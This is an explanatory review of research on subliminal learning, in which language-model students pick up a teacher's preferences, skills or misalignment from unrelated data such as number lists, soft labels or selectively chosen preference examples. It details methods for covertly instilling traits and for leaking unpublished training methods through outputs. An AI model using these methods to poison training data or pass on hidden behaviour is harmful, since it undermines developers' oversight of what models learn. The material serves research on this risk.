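Even with identical starting weights, a student may learn almost nothing about a hidden behaviour if the visible task depends on different parts of the network. The same could be true of a secret, such as an unpublished training method. If knowing the method has little effect on the code a model writes for an unrelated project, a student trained on that code would have little to recover.

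### Learning to recognise digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to study in full. It has ten outputs for the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained on labelled pictures of digits, using only the digit outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It can then recognise digits, even though its training included no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

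Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 different random starts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. On average, the students got 55% of the test digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their scores ranged from 26% to 76%.

The theorem leaves open whether the student keeps moving in a helpful direction after its first step, so they tested this too. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine between them was 0.0075, or an angle of roughly 89.6 degrees. This slight agreement accounted for the whole effect. When they removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students still matched the auxiliary outputs just as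 well.

This also shows why the effect would be hard to notice during training. Nearly all of each update is unrelated to the trait, and the loss curve looks the same whether or not the student is picking up the trait.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared students that shared the teacher's starting weights with students that started from different random weights, the most important comparison for the theorem. The first group reached 75% accuracy, while the second reached 9.5%, no better than guessing. They also found that the learning takes place in the shared hidden layer. A student that could change only this layer reached 73%, while one that could change only its auxiliary output layer stayed at chance.

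An extension of the theory follows the student's digit scores instead of its weights. After one training step, the change in those scores is the teacher's own direction of improvement multiplied by a matrix of the form MMᵀ, which can't reverse a direction. For longer training, the change splits into one part of this form and two others, which come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's other training examples. The extension assumes that these two are noise that averages out. Measurements support this assumption for digits, but it could fail elsewhere.

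Their analysis also implies that more auxiliary outputs should help, because each one gives the student more information about the hidden layer. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few, levelled off somewhere between five and ten, and never got much above 83%. Li and colleagues argue that language models avoid this bottleneck because they have an output for every token in their vocabulary. Their argument is reasonable for soft labels over the whole vocabulary, but less so for sampled tokens.

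The inputs also matter, since J depends on them. Random noise worked better than real pictures of digits. Li and colleagues suggest this is because noise stimulates the hidden layer in many directions, while real pictures stimulate only a few. They found a similar ordering in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that had a preference for cats. Students named cats in 91% of answers after training on the teacher's replies to number requests, 63% after its replies to random gibberish and 34% after its answers to medical questions, against about 3% for the untrained model. These three kinds of text also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't establish the explanation. The 34% figure is probably the most relevant to a laboratory, because code and reports are more like medical answers than random numbers. It is much lower than the figure for number requests but still about ten times the baseline.

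### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues changed every layer at once when they gave the student different random weights. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues changed the layers one at a time and came to a different conclusion about what has to match.

The network has two hidden layers, followed by one output layer for the digits and another for the auxiliary outputs. Giving the student new random weights in both hidden layers weakened transfer, but having enough auxiliary outputs restored it. New weights in the auxiliary output layer nearly eliminated transfer, and new weights in the digit output layer always reduced the student to chance. Transfer survived when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, as long as its two output layers matched the teacher's.

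This works because each auxiliary output is a fixed weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. If the student has the same weighted sums, and enough of them, it can match the teacher on many noise images only by producing similar hidden values. The digit output layer, which the student also shares with the teacher, can then classify digits from those values. In terms of the two-weight example, the student learns to represent the private question as the teacher does. The first-order argument doesn't cover this case, because the student starts far from the teacher and needs long training to get close to it.

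Brockers and colleagues also found several ways to make transfer fail:

- A student that is too narrow can't reproduce the teacher's hidden values, and one that is too wide tends to memorise the noise images.
- With only 1,000 noise images per training pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29%, however many auxiliary outputs there were.
- On handwritten letters, students got worse as the number of classes grew, while their teachers stayed accurate.
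- When the last hidden layer was very large, transfer collapsed even though teacher and student had started with exactly the same weights.

The last failure happened mainly because the student's auxiliary output layer drifted away from the teacher's during training. Accuracy fell much more slowly when that layer was held fixed. So in this small network, matching all the starting weights is neither necessary nor always sufficient.

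It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which use one output layer for numbers, animals and everything else. Brockers and colleagues think that models in the same family may have similar enough output layers for traits to pass between them. Families that split text into different tokens have no natural correspondence between their output layers, and the researchers leave open whether traits can pass between those families.

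### Null results between language models

Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model through numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got the same result for a skill. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, then trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on its answers to unrelated instructions. The Nemotron student got 9.5% of the counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for the untrained model. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it can learn the task. A Qwen student, however, improved a great deal from the same kind of data.

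The comparison is not entirely fair because the two models started with different levels of skill. The correct answers are spread evenly over the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, so always giving the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron was therefore guessing, or close to it, before the experiment, while untrained Qwen already got 27.3%. Strengthening a weak skill may be easier than creating one. The result is still good evidence that this kind of data does little for an unrelated model, but one pair of models can't show that nothing ever passes between unrelated models.

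Two experiments suggest why one model's number lists have so little effect on another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* covers ten traits, four animals and six emotions, in Qwen and OLMo. For each trait, the researchers extracted a steering vector from each model and checked whether adding it helped that model predict number lists from a teacher with the trait. It generally helped when the lists came from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Vectors from two related OLMo models helped with each other's lists.

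*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes a test with random noise added to a model's weights, where the same noisy model served as both teacher and student. If the link between owls and certain numbers rested on meaning, noise should have weakened it. Transfer got substantially stronger instead, while the noise by itself barely changed the model's preferences. The link is probably an accident of one network's weights, and another network will have different accidents. (Even so, some preferences do pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose, where shared meanings can carry them.)

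### How far two models can drift apart

The null results come from models that differ in almost every respect, so they can't show which difference matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, from October 2026, tests two of these differences separately and together, using versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the [chosen animal]". They then trained students on the teacher's number lists and measured the probability that each student gave to that animal.

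They ran thousands of combinations of teachers and training settings and counted the runs in which the student's probability was higher than that of every comparable control student. The table gives the gains for those runs only, in percentage points over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
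| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo-1B) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer got much weaker as the models diverged, but it did not disappear. For models that differed in both starting weights and data order, chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of the runs above every control. A median gain of 0.8 percentage points could at least double the original probability, because the untrained Pythia-160M models gave these animals probabilities of only 0.1% to 1.2%. Sampled answers would probably have missed this gain, which may be one reason earlier work found no transfer between different models.

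Shared starting weights clearly helped traits transfer between Pythia models, but they made no detectable difference among OLMo-1B models trained on different collections of text. There, transfer stood out only when the teacher and student were the same model. Shared starting weights may therefore matter mainly because they are one of several things that make two finished models alike.

The models tested are small and have no instruction training, and the evidence is mostly about animals. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. Pythia and OLMo-1B also divide text into tokens in similar ways. The study therefore shows that different models can sometimes pass on a trait through numbers, but not that the effect would be large enough to matter between two large commercial models.

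Preferences passed between models more easily when students trained on soft labels for text they had written. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. But soft labels include the teacher's probability for "bear", even where the text never mentions one. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the comparison. Almost nothing then passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, although some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Much of the apparent transfer between different models was therefore ordinary distillation of a preference visible in the soft labels.

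The researchers also paired different stages of the same model's pretraining, from step 75,000 to the end at step 143,000. They found no fixed distance between stages at which transfer stopped. The amount of transfer depended largely on the teacher's ability to transmit a preference and the student's ability to acquire it, which developed at different times in pretraining. In Pythia, multiplying a score for the teacher by a score for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. In one case, teachers made from the 85,000-step version of Pythia-160M influenced later versions more than they influenced that version itself. A test that finds no transfer between two copies of one version therefore doesn't show that that version's outputs are harmless to a later one.

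Repeating a training procedure is not enough to get the same model. The researchers retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of the 32 the original developers used. This changes the order in which the machines add up numbers, and the small rounding differences accumulate over 143,000 steps. Preferences transferred between the new model and the original only about as well as they did between the original and a model trained on the data in a different order. For transfer through sampled numbers, the reliable condition is that both models start from the same pretrained weights. A laboratory meets this condition when it fine-tunes an internal research model and a public model from the same checkpoint, but not when it pretrains the public model from scratch, even by the same method.

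## How a trait enters the numbers and how the student recovers it

A shared base model helps a trait pass from teacher to student, but that doesn't explain how a liking for owls changes a list of numbers, or how a student trained on those numbers comes to like owls. The first is easier to explain, because a trait changes a model's predictions far beyond text about the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that tokens related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among the teacher's ten most probable tokens over a hundred times as often as in the original model, but most of the changes in the top ten involved tokens unrelated to animals. The proposed explanations differ mainly over which of these changes matter and how they affect the student.

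### Numbers tied to animals in the output layer

Amir Zur and colleagues at Bau Lab proposed token entanglement in 2025. A language model ends its computation with a hidden vector h, and gives each token t the logit

z_t = u_t · h

where u_t is a fixed output vector for that token. There are far more tokens than dimensions (about 18 times as many in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model), so the output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. If a prompt moves h by a small amount ε along u_owl, the logit of "087" changes by ε(u_087 · u_owl). When that product is positive, a push toward "owl" is also a push toward "087". The product is the same in either order, so a push toward "087" is also a push toward "owl".

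This would explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. The owl prompt makes "087" slightly more common in the teacher's lists, and the student learns to write "087" more often, which as a side effect makes it more likely to write "owl".

Bau Lab supported the idea with prompts alone. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, most animals' entangled numbers also appeared more often in the lists for that animal than in the lists for other animals.

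In another test, with GPT-4.1 nano, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28% when the teacher could write only tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Low-probability tokens therefore matter, but nearly half of the effect remained without them.

Schrodi and colleagues tested the entanglement theory more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, they trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and the students still acquired the preference. So entanglement can't be necessary, although it may still contribute.

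Later measurements also weaken the link to output vectors. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested 20 animals in Llama-3.2-1B. Number prompts raised the probability of 18 of them in the version trained to follow instructions, but only one in the version without that training. The two versions have almost the same output vectors, so the vectors alone can't produce the effect.

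In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested whether the numbers that an animal prompt makes more probable also make the animal more probable. The correlation was weak in Llama-3.1-8B (0.11) and slightly negative in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B still picks up traits from number lists, probably through something other than entangled number tokens. Velmurugan also found that the similarity of output vectors predicted the effect of number prompts less well in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one. None of this work trained a student, so it limits the theory but doesn't settle how transfer happens.

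### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues also had teachers write their most probable token at every step. Teachers with different favourite animals then wrote nearly identical lists. The few tokens that differed are the divergence tokens. For example, after "654, 8", an owl teacher might write 2 where a cat teacher writes 7. When the researchers masked these tokens, leaving them in the text but not training the student to predict them, transfer largely disappeared.

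The preference passed even when the teacher always wrote its first choice instead of drawing at random. Bau Lab's suggestion that tens of thousands of sampled numbers gradually reveal the teacher's low probabilities therefore cannot explain this result. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed best without random draws, but a preference for eagles passed better when sampling was more random. They suggest that this depends on the teacher's confidence. If the owl teacher is confident in 2, it will write 2 every time. If its first choice is still 7 but it gives 2 a somewhat higher probability than the cat teacher does, only sampling can reveal the difference.

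In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on three models, with three animals each. They found the divergence tokens by comparing teachers that favoured five different animals, then trained some students only on those tokens, up to a tenth of the data, and others on the same amount of the other tokens. Overall, this division separated the tokens that carried the trait from the rest better than any other method they tried.

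The researchers also ranked tokens by influence, a gradient-based estimate of how much training on each token pushes the student toward the target animal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 10% of tokens passed on a liking for dogs as effectively as the full dataset, even though they included only a fifth of the divergence tokens. Many divergence tokens therefore seem to contribute little to the trait. In OLMo-3-7B, influence identified a different set of useful tokens than divergence did, so divergence isn't the only sign that a token matters.

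Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but researchers have to look inside the student to explain why learning to write 2 instead of 7 should make it prefer owls.

Schrodi and colleagues found that the early layers are critical, and Nief and colleagues confirmed this by switching trained weights on and off. Most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and at that word they needed only the trained weights in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token on its own) in the first half of the network. When they switched on all the other trained weights instead, the effect disappeared.

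They then copied the outputs of these blocks from a student into an untrained model running under a different system prompt. The untrained model took on the preference when they did this at many positions in the prompt, but not when they did it at the last token before the answer. Later layers apparently have to carry the signal from the earlier tokens to the answer. Early feed-forward blocks normally add facts about a person or thing that the text names, and Nief and colleagues suggest that the student uses this process. If so, it stores "likes owls" much as it would store a fact about Qwen.

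Chauhan and Shah found a similar pattern in the small digit network. Freezing the student's first layer cut its accuracy from 42% to 15%, while freezing the last layer hardly mattered. They also showed that the teacher's outputs can contain information about the digits that the student can't use. When they raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.01, the teacher still recognised about 95% of the digits, and its auxiliary outputs carried almost as much information about them (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84). But the student's accuracy fell from 54% to 10%, because the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared starting point.

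### Weak biases that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, leave the layers aside and work only with the probabilities that a model assigns to whole replies. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's request and r a reply. Their hypothesis, known as log-linearity, is that

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ turns the system prompt into a list of numbers, ψ does the same for the request and reply together, and the brackets stand for the inner product. The hypothesis means that a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of request and reply has approximately low rank. Measurements on real models support this, with lists of about 10,000 numbers capturing much of the structure.

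With ∅ for an empty system prompt, the effect of an owl prompt is the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Each example then gets a score:

Δ(p, r) = log Pr[r | s, p] − log Pr[r | p] ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩

A positive score means the owl prompt makes the reply more probable. Replies written by the owl teacher have a positive score on average, whatever they are about. Their average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model with the prompt and the model without it, which is never negative.

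Syla and Li (2026) analyse fine-tuning in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the researchers behind the theory. They assume that training mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default behaviour, and leaves ψ nearly unchanged. Training on n examples then raises the inner product of φ(∅) with the sum of the examples' ψ vectors. If this sum points partly along v, the student moves toward acting as if it had the owl prompt.

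Tiny biases can be enough for this. Suppose that every ψ vector has length 1 and a component of 0.01 along v, with the rest pointing in a random direction. Each vector is then about 89.4 degrees from v, almost a right angle. In the sum of 10,000 examples, the components along v add up to 100. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √10,000, which is also 100. The sum is therefore about 45 degrees from v, even though someone reading the examples one at a time would not see the bias. A larger dataset would bring the sum's direction even closer to v.

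The same reasoning applies to text that no owl-loving teacher wrote. Calculating a score requires only a model that can assign a probability to the text, so the writer could be a person who has never thought about owls. Some human-written replies will happen to be slightly more probable under an owl prompt, and others slightly less. Keeping only the more probable replies creates a dataset that leans toward owls. The trait comes from the selection, even if nothing in any single reply relates to owls.

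Aden-Ali and colleagues applied this to preference data, in which each request comes with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. Developers use such data to make models more helpful. The score becomes

Δ = (log Pr[r⁺ | s, p] − log Pr[r⁻ | s, p]) − (log Pr[r⁺ | p] − log Pr[r⁻ | p])

For example, suppose the owl prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred reply from −40.0 to −39.7 and lowers that of the rejected reply from −42.0 to −42.1. The gap between them grows from 2.0 to 2.4, so the score is 0.4. The method, called logit-linear selection, keeps the highest-scoring examples and trains the student on them without any system prompt.

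The researchers started from existing preference datasets and removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. A student trained on English examples began to answer in Spanish because the model that selected them had been prompted to respond in Spanish. Other selections made students favour an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the method also increased flattery and misalignment in several student models, compared with training on randomly chosen examples.

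Pairs of preferred and rejected replies work better than single replies. In an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, the ψ vectors all point partly toward what the dataset is meant to teach, which can obscure the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that the differences between paired replies cover more varied directions, so there is more to select from.

The theory's weakest point is its further assumption that different models share roughly the same ψ. This assumption correctly predicts that a selection made with one model can change another. But it also implies that number lists should pass traits between models, and they mostly don't. Perhaps different models represent ordinary prose similarly but arbitrary numbers differently. The theory also doesn't explain why some animals transfer much better than others.

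### A vector that the student copies

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* claims that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher then generates puts a similar vector into the student.

Write h(s, x) for the original model's activations on a number request x under system prompt s, and h′ for the student's. The researchers define two vectors, both averaged over many requests:

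v_teacher = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The researchers compared the change that the prompt makes to the teacher's activations with the change that training makes to the student's. These two vectors came to point in similar directions during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. When the researchers removed the part shared by the vectors for all traits, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and typically had almost no similarity to the other teachers' vectors.

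To find out whether these vectors cause the transfer, they added and removed them:

- **Removing the teacher's vector.** They left the cat prompt in place but deleted v_teacher from the activations while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on these numbers showed almost no preference for cats.
- **Replacing the prompt with the vector.** A model with v_teacher and no cat prompt wrote numbers that did pass on the preference. In several LoRA settings, the students named cats about 20 times as often as the untrained model.
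- **Adding the student's vector.** Adding v_student to the untrained model clearly raised its preference for cats.
- **Removing the student's vector.** Resetting the student's activations along v_student to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

The results were similar with code, with paraphrased instructions and with a teacher that had learned its preference through fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned teacher, adding the student's vector to the untrained model reproduced 58% of the preference.

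The vector also helps a model predict the teacher's numbers, so training on those numbers favors learning it. The untrained model's average loss on the numbers was 0.727 per token. Adding the cat prompt to the context lowered the loss by 0.141, and adding v_teacher at a single token position lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much.

A short calculation shows why training should move the student toward the vector. Let g(r) be the gradient of the log-probability of a reply r with respect to the activations. Adding a small vector v changes the log-probability by about v · g(r), so the steered teacher writes more of the replies for which v · g(r) is positive. Over the untrained model's own replies, v · g averages zero. Over the teacher's replies, it averages about

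E[(v · g)²]

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the vector v has no effect on the numbers. Training therefore pushes the student slightly along v on average, and the calculation doesn't depend on what v means.

The experiments are consistent with this account. When the researchers steered teachers with random vectors, the students learned those too, although the random vectors had no recognisable effect on what the students said. Vectors for happiness or for talking like a pirate changed the students' ordinary prose, while vectors for baby talk and slang, which had barely worked on the teacher, had little effect on the students.

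This suggests a way to predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly v_teacher could make the untrained Qwen2.5-7B favour the animal, then trained a student on numbers from a teacher that liked it. The vector's effect and the student's preference had a correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector was strong, but the preference did not transfer after two passes over the data, though it did after ten. Llama and OLMo showed a similar pattern. Too strong a vector made a model name the animal even as its least favourite, so for Llama and OLMo the researchers counted only settings in which this was rare.

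However, Feng and colleagues later got several animals to transfer, including rabbits and frogs, by tuning the training better. A weak steering vector therefore predicts failure under one set of training conditions but doesn't rule out transfer under others. Averaging activations is only one way to find a vector, and training the student may produce a better vector.

Students may also pick up the topic of a teacher's trait more than the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. The researchers also averaged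 a student's change over many text tokens and added the result to every token in the original model. This moved the model's representations of unrelated pictures toward the trait about twice as far as the student's own training had. Adding the same change to every token can evidently account for much of what a student learns.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that this explanation is incomplete. It compares students of prompted teachers with students of steered ones, in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The students of steered teachers closely imitated their teachers' steering vector, most closely at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of prompted teachers did not, although they picked up the preference at least as well. The researchers then froze the model and trained only a steering vector on the number lists, which worked even better than LoRA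 on lists from steered teachers but failed on lists from prompted teachers.

The two papers measured different things. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* took its cat vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the change that a cat prompt makes while a model is writing numbers. That could explain the poor match, but not the failure to train a vector directly. A more likely reason is that the trained vector acted at only one layer, while a system prompt changes the activations at every layer. In the Qwen experiments that support the steering account, the researchers added the student's vector at all layers. On this evidence, a single vector is a good but incomplete approximation of what many students learn.

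It also fails in the small digit network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that accuracy stayed close to 10% when the student could change only its biases, which is equivalent to learning fixed vectors. The paper doesn't claim to explain transfer in that network.

### Why the optimiser matters

The pull along the teacher's vector is weak, so whether a student follows it depends on how training turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient.

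Suppose one weight's gradient swings between −100 and 100, while another's is a steady 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate has to be small enough to keep the first weight stable, so the second hardly moves. Adam gives both weights steps of similar size. The first weight's steps mostly cancel out, while the second weight keeps moving in one direction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that this is roughly what happens in Qwen2.5-7B. A small share of the LoRA weights had very large gradients. With plain gradient descent, these weights dominated training and the student didn't pick up the preference for cats, even when the researchers raised the learning rate until the final loss matched Adam's. The student did pick it up when they froze the tenth of the weights that Adam slows down the most and used a single step size for the rest, although training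 no longer adapted to individual weights. Adam therefore helps mainly by keeping a few weights from dominating training.

The researchers' conclusion that language models need an adaptive optimiser such as Adam for subliminal learning now looks too strong. Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent worked once they tuned its settings, though the researchers could not reproduce this. Feng and colleagues succeeded with more distinct lists, which fits the idea of a weak but consistent pull, because unrelated gradients then have more chance to cancel out. In the small digit network, plain gradient descent works without special effort. Switching optimiser is therefore not a dependable way to block a trait, and few developers would want to give up Adam anyway.

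### Random numbers without a teacher

In all the number-list experiments so far, a teacher wrote the numbers. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used no teacher. It paired 19,990 requests to continue a list with replies made of random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. A student trained on all of these numbers named elephants about as often as Llama-3.2-1B did without this training.

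They then used this student to estimate how much training on each number in the replies would push the student toward "elephant" rather than other animals. Finally, they trained new students from the original model on the same lists but masked some of the numbers. When they masked the 27% that pushed hardest against elephants, the share of answers naming an elephant rose from 17% to 80%. Masking the 27% that pushed hardest toward elephants cut that share to about zero, and masking random numbers made almost no difference.

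| Favourite animal | Untrained model | After masking the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Animals that the model rarely chose, such as snakes and orangutans, rose only to about 6% to 8%, and polar bears barely moved.

The result makes sense if every number pulls the model slightly toward or away from elephants. In the full set these pulls cancel out, so removing numbers that pull one way leaves a net pull the other way. The information about elephants enters through the mask, which the researchers chose using the model's own gradients on questions about favourite animals. The random numbers contain no message about elephants, just as the human-written replies in the preference datasets contain none about Spanish.

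The effect was also spread across many of the numbers. The researchers sorted the numbers into ten equal groups by influence and masked one group at a time. The share naming elephants rose steadily from 1%, when they masked the most pro-elephant group, to 50%, when they masked the most anti-elephant one. This is consistent with the earlier finding on divergence tokens, even though those are sparse. When teachers always write their most probable token, most tokens are the same whichever animal the teacher prefers, so only the few that differ can identify the trait. With a mask, the researchers can use any number in the data.

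The scores depended heavily on the exact model. Estimates from the untrained model worked much less well, raising the elephant share to only 25–28%, even though the new students started from that model. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order, so nobody could compile a general list of "elephant numbers" to delete. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and don't know why it works.

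### How the accounts fit together

Log-linearity and steering vectors largely describe the same process. Adding a vector v to the activations changes the log-probability of a reply by about v · g(r), where g(r) is a gradient. Under log-linearity, the change is ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩, so g(r) corresponds to ψ(p, r). In both cases, many slightly biased replies add up to a push in one direction. Influence scores also come from an inner product of gradients, so Long and Paulo's experiment relies on the same arithmetic.

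Divergence tokens are the places where the teacher's vector changes which digit the teacher writes. Entangled tokens don't explain the whole effect, but they could be one way this happens, because a shift in the hidden vector raises the score of every token whose output vector points in a similar direction.

The accounts differ on how much transmission depends on the particular model. A trait should pass between any two models if ψ is the same in all of them, but only between closely related models if ψ depends on incidental details of one network's weights. Both can be true for different kinds of data, with prose closer to the first case and numbers closer to the second.

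None of the accounts yet explains why students learn the general push in some runs and memorise the lists in others, although Feng and colleagues' work on rank and data size shows some of the conditions. A constant vector pushes a model in the same direction whatever the question. This suits a favourite animal or a pirate's manner of speaking, but not counting letters, where the answer depends on the word. Some skills do pass between models even though a steering vector fails to reproduce them.

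## Skills, backdoors and other behaviour that has been transmitted

A single sentence in a system prompt can give a model a favourite animal, but it can't teach the model to do something it has never learned. In 2025, a commenter on *Subliminal Learning*, a LessWrong post, guessed that training a student on unrelated outputs has the same limit. It might make the student more likely to do things it could already do, but wouldn't teach it anything new. Some later results suggested the same. Morgulis and Hewitt found in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that number lists from a prompted teacher did not pass on a bias that relates several things, such as "AI is superior to humans".

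Dubiński and colleagues tested the guess directly in October 2026. A student did learn something entirely new, though only from soft labels.

### An arbitrary function

The researchers needed a skill that no base model could already have. They built a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3 and 25 into 5, 6, −3 and 3. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed five passes over 50,000 worked examples to learn this function well.

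The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers discarded any text that contained digits or words from the task. The student trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Soft labels include tokens that don't appear in the text, so the researchers removed digits, number words and task words from them too.

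They scored the student by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that its predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − correct value)² / Σ(correct value − average)²

The researchers calculated R² for each of the four outputs and took the mean. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always gives the average scores 0, and one with larger errors than that scores below 0.

On 3,000 new inputs, the student scored 0.38 and its teacher 0.92. The best linear fit, a formula that only adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.27, so the student had apparently learned some of the function's curvature. Its approximation was still rough, with an average error of 3.7, compared with 5.5 for always giving the mean output. Most correct outputs lie between −25 and 22.

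The 0.38 is also the best of three attempts. With two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits (0.27 and 0.26), although the teachers had learned those functions just as well. The results are strong evidence that something about the function passed to the students, since no model could have guessed it, but weaker evidence that the nonlinear part did. The evidence for the nonlinear part comes mainly from one network, since the students of the other two beat the linear fit on only one and two of the four outputs respectively.

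A student trained on the same text, in the form of sampled tokens, scored 0.00. It did learn to answer with four whole numbers every time, which the untrained model did on only 3 of the 3,000 inputs. The word lists also had commas between items, so they showed part of the format. At this scale, the commenter's guess was right for sampled text but wrong for soft labels. The researchers don't report trying a larger amount of sampled text, which may raise the score above zero.

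### Letter counting and exam questions

Sampled tokens worked much better for a skill that the student already had in a weak form. In the letter-counting experiment, the task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a set of 11 to 13 words. The teacher learned this from 39,600 examples and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. The researchers filtered out anything to do with counting letters or spelling.

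Training on these answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions, got 26.6%. The researchers then repeated the experiment, applying LoRA in both teacher and student only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. The researchers don't know why this restriction helps, and few developers would adopt it.

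The difference between the two tasks matters for research secrets. A laboratory's unpublished method often combines techniques that a base model already knows something about, so a tendency to combine them may be more like letter counting than like an arbitrary function. This is a guess, because nobody has tested this kind of skill.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that even exam performance can pass through number lists. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B teacher on practice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then trained a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, on 3,000 of the teacher's number lists. The student's score on separate test questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. A student whose teacher had not been trained on the science questions scored 47.4%.

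This result is surprising because the two models don't share a base model, and it needs repeating because most of the conditions had only one training run. The two Gemma students gained nothing on the same test, though only one had started near the top score. The student may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than at science. On GPQA, a harder set of 198 questions, the gain through numbers was 3.5 percentage points, but the control student gained 2.0, a difference of three correct answers.

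### What a prompt or a steering vector can reproduce

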